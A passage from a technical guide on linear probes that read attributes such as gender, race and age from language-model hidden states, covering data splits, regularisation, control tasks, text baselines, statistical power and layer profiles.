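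The way the data is split can also lower a probe's score. Yen's training data came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, much like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". A random split often put one text of a pair in the training part and the other in the held-out part. At layer 8 the probe was right only 24.4% of the time, far worse than guessing, because the most similar text it had seen had the opposite label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

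Hai and Li kept pairs together and never used the same context, such as a profession in a given sentence frame, for both training and testing. Random splits raised the AUC by at most 0.011. Hai and Li explain that every context appeared with both groups, so recognising it did not help the probe. However, they spread eight pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", over 340 contexts, so the same words appeared in both training and testing. Their AUC of 1.000 for all six models on texts that name a group therefore shows that a probe can recognise familiar words in new sentences, which is a weaker result than recognising new words for the same group.

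For data from real people, the equivalent is to split by person. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) kept each speaker's recordings in the same part of the split, except in the speaker identification task, where the probe needs training examples of every voice it is tested on.

### Rescaling the vectors

Step 3 replaces each coordinate *hⱼ* with (*hⱼ* − *mⱼ*)/*sⱼ*, where *mⱼ* and *sⱼ* are its mean and standard deviation over the training texts. Including the held-out texts in these statistics would leak information about them into training.

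Rescaling matters because the size of hidden states varies between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the average within-group variance of a coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A probe needs larger weights when its inputs are smaller, and the usual fitting method penalises large weights. Without rescaling, the same penalty would constrain the Llama probe and hardly affect the Gemma probe.

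Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead divided each vector by the root mean square of its own coordinates. This rescaling uses no statistics from other texts, so it can't leak information from the held-out data, but it discards the vector's length.

### Two ways to fit the probe

The most common probe is *logistic regression*. It turns a hidden state h into the probability that the text belongs to group A:

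p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b are what the probe learns. With *y* = 1 for texts from group A and *y* = 0 for group B, training looks for the values that minimise

−Σ [*y* log p + (1 − *y*) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training texts and grows quickly when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term, called *regularisation*, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

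The *mean-difference probe* needs no search. It takes the average vector of each group, μ_A and μ_B, and sets w = μ_A − μ_B. It assigns a text to group A if

w·h > w·(μ_A + μ_B)/2

which means that the text lies on A's side of the midpoint between the averages.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the calculation. Group A has points at (2, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), and group B has points at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3). The averages are (7/3, 2) and (1/3, 2), and their difference is w = (2, 0). The second coordinate therefore has no weight, and the threshold on the first is 4/3, halfway between 7/3 and 1/3. A new point at (1.5, 5) goes to group A because 1.5 is greater than 4/3, even though its second coordinate is larger than any in the training data.

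Logistic regression can place the boundary elsewhere. When a line separates the groups perfectly, weakening the penalty moves the boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest points on both sides. In this example, that position is 1.5 on the first axis, so the new point would lie exactly on the boundary.

The mean-difference probe does worse when coordinates vary together. Suppose the second coordinate reflects the length of the text, and the model also adds it to the first. Group A is now at (3, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3), and group B at (1, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The averages still differ by (2, 0), but the threshold moves to 10/3, so the probe assigns (3, 1) to the wrong group. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the added length and classifies all six points correctly.

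The general form of this correction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the coordinates vary together within the groups. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression estimates this direction too. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than the thousands of coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker added a constant to its diagonal. With a very large constant, w points in the direction of the mean difference. With a moderate one, the AUC for truthfulness and sentiment was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference.

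Logistic regression or the corrected direction is better for measuring readability, because a low score from the mean difference may only reflect unrelated variation. The mean difference is useful for steering, where Sadeghi and Becker found that directions close to it usually worked better than the best probe.

### How much regularisation

Software libraries often express the penalty as C, the inverse of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty. Too strong a penalty can make a probe miss information that is easy to read. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), setting C to one divided by the number of training examples cut the probe's accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418, on a task with 11 classes and 64,000 training examples.

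With a weak penalty, the probe can fit the training texts almost perfectly even if it has learned nothing general. Hai and Li saw this at C = 1, a common default that *It's How You Ask* also used. When only 30% of the texts mentioned the attribute, the training AUC stayed near 1. The growth rates they report imply that doubling the number of texts narrowed the gap between training and held-out AUC by only 4–8%, compared with 18–23% at C = 0.01, a stronger penalty.

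The safest way to choose λ is to try several values on texts left out of the final score. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried four values on a tenth of their data and chose 0.01. The same precaution applies to choosing the layer, because the best of 25 held-out scores is partly due to luck. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by fixing the layer in advance. When they later tried ten depths in each model, no layer's AUC was more than 0.006 above that of the layer they had fixed.

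### Whether a linear probe is enough

A linear probe cannot find an attribute that depends on a combination of coordinates, such as whether two numbers are both high or both low, but a network with one hidden layer can. Schröder and colleagues compared the two on last-layer hidden states averaged over each text. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters, most of which, such as BERT, OPT and Pythia, had no alignment training.

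The performance measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), whose chance level is the group's share of the texts. The linear classifier performed slightly better overall (*d* = 0.079). Here *d* is the average difference divided by the spread of the results, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. Performance varied much more between datasets than between classifiers.

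| Dataset | Source of the labels | PR-AUC of the linear classifier, by model family | Better classifier, where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS (the Bias in Bios biographies) | Pronouns in the text | 0.97–1.00 | – |
| WinoQueer (statements about LGBTQ+ people) | Written for the purpose, then reviewed | 0.99–1.00 | – |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | Written for the purpose, then reviewed | 0.54–0.99 | – |
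| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | Written for the purpose, then reviewed | 0.24–0.80 | Linear, *d* = 0.35 |
| TwitterAAE (tweets) | Automatic labels for dialect | 0.50–0.94 | Non-linear, *d* = 0.55 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | Crowd workers marked every group mentioned | 0.16–0.60 | Non-linear, *d* = 0.47 |
| SBIC (hate speech) | Crowd workers marked only groups under attack | 0.08–0.31 | Linear, *d* = 0.10 |
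| ImplicitHate (hate speech) | Crowd workers marked only groups under attack | 0.11–0.23 | – |

The near-perfect scores on BIOS are the least surprising. The label comes from the pronouns, and the averaged vector includes the vector for every "he" and "she", so the classifier only has to detect a word that defines the label.

The low scores on hate speech are harder to interpret. "Women deserve equal pay" mentions women but attacks nobody, so it would have no group label under SBIC's rules but would count as a mention of women under Jigsaw's. A classifier that detects mentions of women perfectly would get this sentence right on Jigsaw and wrong on SBIC. Annotators also disagree about who is under attack. A PR-AUC of 0.2 may therefore reflect the labels more than the hidden states, and it could still be far above chance for a group that appears in 2% of the texts.

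Poor labels also weaken the comparison between classifiers. If a third of the labels were wrong, both classifiers would do badly, and equal scores would be weak evidence about whether the attribute is encoded linearly. A more flexible classifier could also score higher by learning the annotators' habits. To check for this, Schröder and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the others, using mainly the model families on which the non-linear classifier had done well.

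When trained on Jigsaw, the non-linear classifier scored 0.116 higher than the linear probe on new Jigsaw comments and 0.039 to 0.070 higher on the six other datasets tested. Because the advantage carried over to other datasets, it is unlikely to come from one set of annotators. When trained on SBIC, the non-linear classifier scored 0.056 lower than the linear probe on SBIC and as much as 0.144 lower on other datasets. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training texts as SBIC or ImplicitHate, which probably explains much of the difference, since a flexible classifier needs more data.

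Llama-3.2-1B was an exception. On its hidden states, the non-linear classifier outperformed the linear probe even after training on SBIC, with a lead of 0.228 when tested on the biographies. Other Llama models did not show this consistently, so the result can't be generalised to the family.

Smaller experiments favour the linear probe. Hai and Li compared it with two non-linear classifiers, using 300 texts at a time, in 72 combinations of model, attribute and share of texts that mentioned the attribute. The median AUC was 0.015 lower than the linear probe's for a network with one hidden layer and 0.068 lower for a kernel classifier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found no significant gain from a small network on OLMo2-1B, although that model had the most room for improvement.

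A linear probe is enough for a few hundred texts, but with tens of thousands it is worth also training a non-linear probe and testing any advantage on a second dataset with different annotators. Less is known about aligned models, but Hai and Li's results give little reason to expect them to differ. Their small non-linear network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four of the 72 combinations. Three of those were on BERT, so at most one was on the aligned Qwen model.

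## Deciding whether a score shows anything

Both high and low probe scores can mislead. An AUC of 0.98 may reflect only the words "as a mother" in the prompt, which a reader could spot without access to the model. If very few of the test texts give any clue to gender, an AUC of 0.55 may be close to the best that even an ideal probe could achieve. Researchers guard against the first error by comparing the probe with classifiers that should do worse. Guarding against the second requires calculating the highest score an ideal probe could reach on the test, preferably before anyone trains the probe.

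### Shuffled labels

To find out what scores chance alone would produce, a researcher can keep the hidden states, assign the labels "woman" and "man" at random, and train and score the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, repeated this ten times and took the mean. The individual scores are worth keeping too, because they show how far a score can differ from 0.5 by chance. If the scores with random labels range from 0.44 to 0.57, a score of 0.55 on the real labels is no evidence that the probe can detect gender from the hidden states.

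Researchers have to repeat every choice from the real run in the shuffled runs. A researcher who tries 25 layers and reports the best should also take the best of 25 after each shuffle. Hai and Li measured how often ignoring this leads to false alarms by running their whole procedure on random noise in place of hidden states. Each test was meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time. Among batches of 24 uncorrected tests, 83–95% had at least one false alarm.

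Shuffling labels within categories tests whether a probe scores well only because it detects the category. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will help a model when copied into another run. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still had a higher AUC on both models tested, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

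For gender, the obvious category to shuffle labels within is topic, because women and men differed in the topics they discussed in the PRISM conversations. Shuffling within each topic preserves that difference, so a probe that detects only topic will do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights may also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They call this a *control task* and define the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

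The real task was to sort words into 45 grammatical categories using the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task used meaningless labels, which a probe could only memorise. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer had added 0.1 points to accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. This is a good argument for linear probes, although their 71.2% accuracy on the control task shows that they memorise too.

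A control task for gender could give each first name a random label and use that label in every sentence containing the name. A linear probe on gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 weights and a constant, so it can fit any labelling of up to 2,881 points unless the points are specially arranged. It can therefore easily memorise the labels of fifty names. If the same names appear in the training and test sentences, the probe may do well on the random labels, and its score on the real ones is then weak evidence. If the test names are new, no probe can predict their random labels, so learning something general helps only on the real task.

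*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, without distinguishing between labels for words and labels for whole sentences. When each word has its own random label, a probe can learn which label goes with which word, so the test measures memorization. Giving each sentence its own random label leaves no rule to learn, and the score then reflects only luck. The survey also treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. For protected attributes this is not enough, because a probe that detects the word "she" may be picking up real information that was already plain in the text.

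Low selectivity can mislead as well. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its real score, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was not especially prone to memorising. Control tasks assume that the hidden states contain nothing useful for predicting the random labels, but a hidden state that preserves a word's identity makes any labelling of words easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo. The first layer had slightly higher real accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because it keeps more information about word identity.

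### Text baselines

Researchers need a *text baseline* to test whether the hidden states add anything to the words of the prompt, because neither kind of random label can show this. A text baseline is a simple classifier trained on the same texts and labels as the probe, but with only the words as input. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has inferred anything.

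This comparison changes how to interpret a well-known result. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) presented a chat interface that shows users what the model appears to assume about them. The interface used linear probes trained to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The training data were the role-played conversations mentioned earlier, which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote under instructions to reflect the user's attribute. Accuracy was 94–98% for probes that read the hidden state after an added prompt about the user, and 91–96% for those that read it at the end of the user's own message.

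For *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg trained text baselines on the released conversations, 2,900 to 4,500 for each attribute. The baselines used only single words, word pairs, and strings of two to four characters.

| Attribute | Probe after a prompt about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message | Text baseline (95% interval) | Baseline trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama's |
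|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no Llama conversations released |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.90 |

For all four attributes, the accuracy of the probe that followed a prompt about the user lies within the baseline's interval. The probes at the end of the user's message all scored below the baseline's estimate. A baseline given only the user's messages reached an accuracy of 0.91–0.98, so the clues did not come mainly from the chatbot's replies. The baselines did worse on characters written by Llama (last column), which shows that they had also learned something about how GPT-3.5 writes such characters.

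A linear probe can read these attributes from the hidden states of these conversations, but the published accuracies cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat builds a model of its user. The role-played users put their attributes into words, so the scores could be the same whether the model had drawn conclusions about the users or only carried their words forward.

Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not just picking up raw text, because accuracy rose with depth in the model. The rise is weak evidence. A probe's input is a single vector, and attention may take several layers to bring together words from all over a conversation, so accuracy could rise even if the vector only collected telltale words. A test with real people is more relevant, because their conversations were not written to display an attribute. Nineteen participants used the interface, and after six turns the probes'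 average accuracy was 78%. However, the sample is small, and a text baseline might have done as well on what the participants typed.

Testing the probe on texts whose wording doesn't help the baseline is a better way to separate the model's contribution from that of the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example using probes that predict whether a statement is true. A text baseline trained on comparisons between numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, which is no better than guessing. The published probes, trained on the same comparisons, scored 0.97.

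Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test on first names works the same way, because they trained the probes only on stated identity. A word classifier trained on statements such as "I'm a woman" would have no information about the name Connor. The link between Connor and men must come from the language model's own training, so this result is stronger evidence than a higher score on stated gender would be. But it only shows what the model has learned about names, which is less than showing that it models a particular user.

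### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* turns the comparison into a scale. The *floor* is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, such as the words alone. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender in the role-played conversations, with the ceiling set to 1, U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, but this estimate is very uncertain. U would be 0.45 if the floor were at the bottom of its interval (0.89) and zero if it were at the top (0.94). When an attribute can almost always be predicted from the text alone, even an accurate measurement of the probe reveals little about the model.

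On Llama-2-70B, a published probe that predicts the location of places around the world from their names explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates, and a baseline that used only the spelling of the names explained 61%. The probe therefore explained (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 77% of the variation that the baseline left unexplained. For places in New York City, the baseline did nearly as well as the probe (33% against 36%), partly because the names include boroughs and numbers. The score of 0.91 for world places is lower than the 0.98 for users' ages, but it is much better evidence that the model contributes something.

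The floor a probe must beat depends on which simple inputs the researcher includes. In records of Othello games, the floor for predicting a piece's colour was 0.62 when the inputs were only the move number and the square. It rose to 0.80 when they also included which player had placed the piece, without any information about pieces flipped since. A linear probe for black against white scored 0.74, above the first floor but below the second. For gender, a baseline that uses only pronouns would be equally easy to beat, and adding family words, topics and the spelling of names makes the comparison fairer.

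A related check, *conditional probing*, trains one classifier on the simple inputs and another on the simple inputs plus the hidden state. This avoids penalising a hidden state for losing words that the baseline still has. Adding the hidden state lowered accuracy by 0.001 for classifying pieces as black or white, but raised it by 0.18 for classifying them as "my piece" or "your piece".

The ceiling is harder to estimate. Setting it to 1 assumes that the text always reveals the attribute. That is reasonable for role-played users but wrong for most ordinary conversations, where even an excellent probe would look poor against a ceiling of 1.

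### Why an excellent probe can score 0.65

Hai and Li provide a formula for the ceiling when only some texts contain evidence. They call a text *marked* if it carries a clue to the attribute, and they call the fraction of such texts the *marked share*, α. On marked texts, the hidden states of the two groups form two clouds, each normally distributed with the same spread. The *separation*, s, is the distance between the centres of these clouds in units of that spread. Unmarked texts form a third cloud halfway between the other two, and their position does not depend on the label.

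Since AUC compares one random text from each group, the calculation only has to consider which of the two is marked.

- Both are marked with probability α². The probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two scores varies more than either score alone.
- Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1−α). The clouds are then only half as far apart, and the chance of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
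- Neither is marked with probability (1−α)², which leaves a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the highest AUC that any linear probe can reach:

maximum AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

Take a separation of 2. If every text is marked, the maximum is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. If only 30% are marked, it is

0.09 × 0.921 + 0.42 × 0.760 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.65

The model's representation of gender is the same in both cases. Only the mix of texts has changed.

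As the separation s grows, both Φ terms approach 1 and the maximum AUC approaches ½ + α(2−α)/2, which is 0.755 when the marked share α is 0.3. In the social posts described above, annotators thought they could infer the writer's gender 18.3% of the time. If a model could use only those same posts, its AUC could not exceed 0.67 even with perfect separation. Under the formula's assumptions, this limit applies to every classifier, so a more flexible probe cannot make up for evidence missing from the texts.

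Perfect scores are poor for comparing models because the AUC barely changes once the separation is large. When every text is marked, the formula gives a maximum AUC above 0.997 at a separation of 4. Hai and Li measured a separation of 8.3 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 39.8 for age in GPT-2 XL, and the AUC was 1.000 in both cases.

The separation s between two groups is given by s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between their average hidden states and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. When there are more coordinates than texts, random differences between the averages add up to an apparent separation. In a simulation with 768 coordinates, 300 texts and two identical groups, the direct estimate was 3.24 when the true value was zero. Hai and Li therefore estimate Δ separately on two halves of the data so that the random parts mostly cancel, which gave an estimate of 0.50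 in the same simulation.

### How large the test has to be

Even with a real signal, a small test may not distinguish it from luck. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on held-out texts varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of held-out texts from each group. For 50 women and 50 men, σ₀ is 0.058. A useless probe will exceed 0.60 about one time in twenty, so a score of 0.55 on 100 texts is unremarkable. With 200 of each, σ₀ is 0.029, and the corresponding limit is 0.55.

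The *detection threshold*, α*, is the smallest marked share at which a test has a good chance of finding the signal. Hai and Li give it as

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n)

Here n is the total number of held-out texts, split evenly between the groups, and s is the separation. The acceptable chance of a false alarm is δ, and the acceptable chance of missing a real signal is γ. A standard normal variable falls below z₁₋δ with probability 1−δ, and below z₁₋γ with probability 1−γ. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, z₁₋δ is 1.645 and z₁₋γ is 0.842, which add up to about 2.49.

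With a separation of 2 and 100 held-out texts, α* is 2.05 × 2.49 / (2 × 10) = 0.25, so at least a quarter of the texts have to contain a clue. With 400 texts, α* falls to 0.13, so halving the threshold takes four times as many texts.

The constant 2.05 holds only for weak signals. To get it, Hai and Li replace the curve Φ with a straight line that touches it at zero. The line keeps climbing as s grows, whereas the real gain in AUC levels off. At a separation of 10, the straight line implies that each extra percentage point of marked texts adds 2.8 points to the AUC, but the true gain is never more than one point. The threshold then comes out far too low. Solving the full formula for α shows the size of the error:

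| Separation s | Held-out texts n | α* from the shortcut | α* from the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 400 | 13% | 14% |
| 10 | 100 | 5% | 16% |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5% | 7.5% |

For a separation of 2, the shortcut slightly underestimates how many marked texts a test needs. For well-separated groups, a researcher who relied on it would use only a third of the number needed. In their discussion of real models, Hai and Li acknowledge that above a separation of about 6 the threshold stops depending on s and is roughly (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/√(3n). All 24 of their main measurements fall in this range, so the formula in their abstract does not apply to any of them.

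It is safer to calculate the number of held-out texts directly:

n ≥ (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)² / (3 × (maximum AUC − ½)²)

For a separation of 2 and a marked share of 0.3, the maximum AUC is 0.647 and the test needs about 95 texts. If the marked share falls to 0.1, the test needs about 790.

These numbers are minimums, because they assume that the probe has found the best direction. In simulations with weak signals, trained probes needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times higher than the threshold. Cross-validation also makes the AUC vary more, because the probes share training texts and their scores on different parts of the data are therefore not independent. In Hai and Li's noise tests, the AUC varied up to 1.31 times as much as σ₀ implies. To be safe, they multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of texts required. Repeating the split with five random seeds doesn't create five independent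 tests, and treating the repeats as independent raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 22% and 32%.

### How well the formula predicted real scores

Hai and Li tested the formula on their six models and four attributes. For each of the 24 combinations, they measured the separation on marked sentences such as "The woman works as a nurse". They then mixed in unmarked sentences about a "person" or "individual" and compared the probe's AUC with the formula's prediction at nine different proportions of marked sentences, using 300 texts each time. They did not adjust the formula to fit these scores.

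The median error across the 24 combinations was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. With a marked share of 0.3, the formula gave a maximum of about 0.755 in every case, and the measured scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. On the aligned Qwen model, the scores were 0.686 for gender, 0.722 for race, 0.718 for religion and 0.721 for age. One would expect probes trained on a few hundred texts to score below the maximum.

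The agreement is good, and it confirms that unmarked texts dilute the score as the formula describes. But the experiment hardly tests the role of separation, because every separation was above 8 and the predicted curve was therefore practically the same for all 24 combinations. Most of the evidence for that role comes from simulated data, where the best direction was known and the formula was accurate to within 0.006.

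At a marked share of 0.3, combinations with greater separation also had higher measured AUCs, with a rank correlation of 0.85, which the formula does not predict. This is probably because only about 90 of the 300 training texts were marked, and the right direction is easier to learn from 90 texts when the groups are far apart.

More natural sentences provide a small test of the formula at lower separations. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the templates and kept 208 pairs in which the marker survived. Separation fell by about half or more, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. At 2.8 the formula predicts an AUC of 0.977, and the probe scored 0.984. For race in the same model, the separation was 5.7, which implies an AUC above 0.999, but the probe scored 0.990. The formula assumes normal distributions, which evidently only approximate the data.

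A further assumption is that the unmarked texts lie midway between the groups. They were reasonably close to the middle in 22 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, where the unmarked texts lay beyond the centre of one group. The prediction errors in these two cases were no larger than elsewhere.

The assumption that unmarked texts carry no information is more doubtful. It held by construction in the main experiment, because Hai and Li gave those texts random labels. To test it, they took 160 unmarked sentences about 16 occupations, nine dominated by men and seven by women. A gender probe trained only on marked texts separated the male-dominated occupations from the female-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, highest on Qwen. The probe therefore tended to score a sentence about a "person" who works as a nurse somewhat like one about a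 woman.

Probes trained directly on the occupation sentences reached an AUC of 1.000, but this result is much weaker evidence. The train-test split separated sentence contexts but not occupations, so "nurse" could appear in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore succeed by memorising which of the 16 occupations belonged to which group. A control task with random labels for the occupations would show how much of the score came from memorisation.

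Stereotypes in unmarked texts affect the score when the labels follow them. When Hai and Li repeated the gender experiment with labels that partly agreed with the occupational stereotype, the AUC levelled off at 0.64–0.69 as the marked share shrank, instead of falling towards 0.5. In real data, most nurses are women, so a researcher who counts only explicit mentions of gender will underestimate the evidence in the texts. A score above the formula's maximum may result from this underestimate rather than from an error.

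A misleading pattern in the training data can also lower a probe's score. When women's sentences in the training set were mostly about professions and men's mostly about traits, or the reverse, the probe partly learned that difference. Its AUC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 to 0.615 at the strongest setting. The effect did not show when every text was marked, because scores stayed at the ceiling.

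### A decision rule

Before training, the researcher should count the marked texts, choose the smallest separation that would matter, and use the full formula to calculate how many held-out texts are required. Hai and Li recommend reporting a test with fewer than that number as "underpowered". After training, the researcher should compare the score with one obtained using shuffled labels and with a text baseline's score on the same held-out texts. The result concerns whether the attribute can be read from the hidden states, not whether the model uses it.

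| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High: above the shuffled runs and clearly above the text baseline, including on new names and wording | A linear probe can read the attribute, and the hidden states add something to the words |
| High: above the shuffled runs but no better than the text baseline | A linear probe can read the attribute, but the score is no evidence of an inference by the model |
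| Low: no better than the shuffled runs, in a test that was large enough | At this layer, there is no linear signal as strong as the chosen separation |
| Inconclusive: no better than the shuffled runs, in a test that was too small | The test cannot tell a missing signal from a missed one; add texts or raise the marked share |

Suppose a probe scores 0.52 on 200 held-out job applications, and the smallest separation of interest is 2. If 30% of the applications contain a clue to gender, the test requires about 95 texts, or about 190 with cross-validation, so the low score is evidence against a signal of that strength. If only 10% contain a clue, the test requires at least 790 texts, so the score is inconclusive.

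## Following the attribute from the first layer to the last

A *layer profile* is a curve that shows how well probes read an attribute at each layer of a model. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's hidden states, using the same texts, labels and split, and plots the held-out scores against the layer number. For gpt-oss-20b the curve has 25 points, starting with the initial vectors at layer 0. Repeating the scan with shuffled labels gives a band of scores around chance, and the attribute becomes readable roughly where the real curve rises above that band.

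Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth. Layer 15 is 47% of the way through a 32-layer model, but only 31% of the way through a 48-layer one.

The curve can fall even if the model has not deleted the attribute. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so earlier information stays there unless a later update cancels it. Later layers also add unrelated content, which can make the attribute harder to read. With a separation of 4, the best possible AUC is 0.998 when every text is marked. If later layers double the spread within each group and leave the averages unchanged, the separation falls to 2 and the best possible AUC to 0.92.

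A flat curve can also mislead. When every sentence named a group, Hai and Li found an AUC of about 1 at every depth of the two models they scanned in full, so the curve could not show where the groups were furthest apart. Plotting the separation itself, or including unmarked texts, avoids this problem.

### Why the token position matters

In "Maria applied for the accounting job", the vector for "job" contains no information about the name until attention moves it there, in layer 1 at the earliest and possibly much later. The average of all the token vectors includes the name from the start, though in a long text the name makes up only a small part of it.

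The same model can therefore produce two different profiles for the same attribute. A profile from the last token may start at chance and rise as attention carries information from the name to that token. A profile from the average may be highest in the first few layers, where each vector still mostly reflects its own word. Neither profile alone shows at which layer the model infers that the applicant is a woman.

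### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Choosing the layer after seeing the scores favours layers that scored well by chance. If 25 probes have no predictive power and their scores are independent, the highest AUC will on average be about 1.97 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.5. With 50 women and 50 men in the test set, the standard deviation is 0.058, so the highest AUC would average 0.61. With 200 of each, it would still average 0.56.

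These numbers are upper estimates for a real model. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so their scores are correlated, and picking the best layer raises the score less than it would if the layers were independent.

Scoring the chosen layer once on separate texts avoids the inflation that comes from picking the layer with the best score. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports both cross-validated and separate test accuracy for probes on academic text that a model produced under assigned personas. The best layer for nationality was layer 18, with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968 and a test accuracy of 1.000. The two other properties also peaked at layer 18. Accuracy was 0.884 in cross-validation and 0.870 on the test texts for one, and 0.940 and 0.963 for the other. The choice of layer had evidently not inflated the cross-validated scores by much.

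The text baseline in that experiment scored 0.371 for nationality in cross-validation, well below the 0.499 that the probes reached with shuffled labels. A score so far below chance suggests a faulty split, like the one Yen corrected. The large gap between probe and baseline may therefore overstate how much information the hidden states add beyond the text.

### Names and wording in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct

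*It's How You Ask* compares two possible signs of gender in the same prompts, the style of the request and the name in the sign-off. GPT-4 rewrote requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguistic research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other used more direct wording. Each request ended with an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. This gave 2,068 prompts for the probes.

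| Layer | Accuracy for the gender of the name | Accuracy for the style of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.50 | About 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 0.962 |
| 5 (peak for both) | 0.717 | 0.988 |
| Later layers | 0.61–0.68 in most | Above 0.960 up to layer 28, the last |

Luck in choosing the layer cannot explain a score of 0.717. With more than 2,000 prompts, the accuracy of a probe that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the best of 29 independent attempts would average only 0.52. The later decline also looks real, since the scores at layer 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.013 across the five parts of the data.

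It is less clear what the probe learned about names. The random splits allowed the same names to appear in the training and test data, so the probe could have scored well by memorising a short list of them, which makes 0.717 look low. The style score is high, but the labels follow directly from the wording, so a classifier that counted words would probably do well too. In the email prompts, for example, the style associated with women averaged 9.0 hedges and the other style averaged 3.3.

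The chance-level score at layer 0 is odd because the paper describes the probes' input as an average over all tokens. At layer 0 that average already includes the vectors for the name and for every "maybe", which a linear probe should be able to use. Chance accuracy at layer 0 followed by a jump to 0.962 at layer 1 would be expected if the probes read only the last token and that token was the same in every prompt, such as a marker in the chat template. If they did, the profile for names shows how much information about the name attention had carried to the end of the prompt, and dilution in an average did not cause the low scores.

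Style also affected GPT-4's replies more than the names did. Prompts in the style associated with women received less formal replies, while the gender of the sign-off name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity. Because the probes were run on Llama rather than GPT-4, we can't conclude that weak readability caused the lack of effect.

### Early peaks in GPT-2 and BERT

Hai and Li stored hidden states at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of all six models. They compared layers only in GPT-2 Small and BERT, where they probed every layer. Both models have 12 layers and no alignment training.

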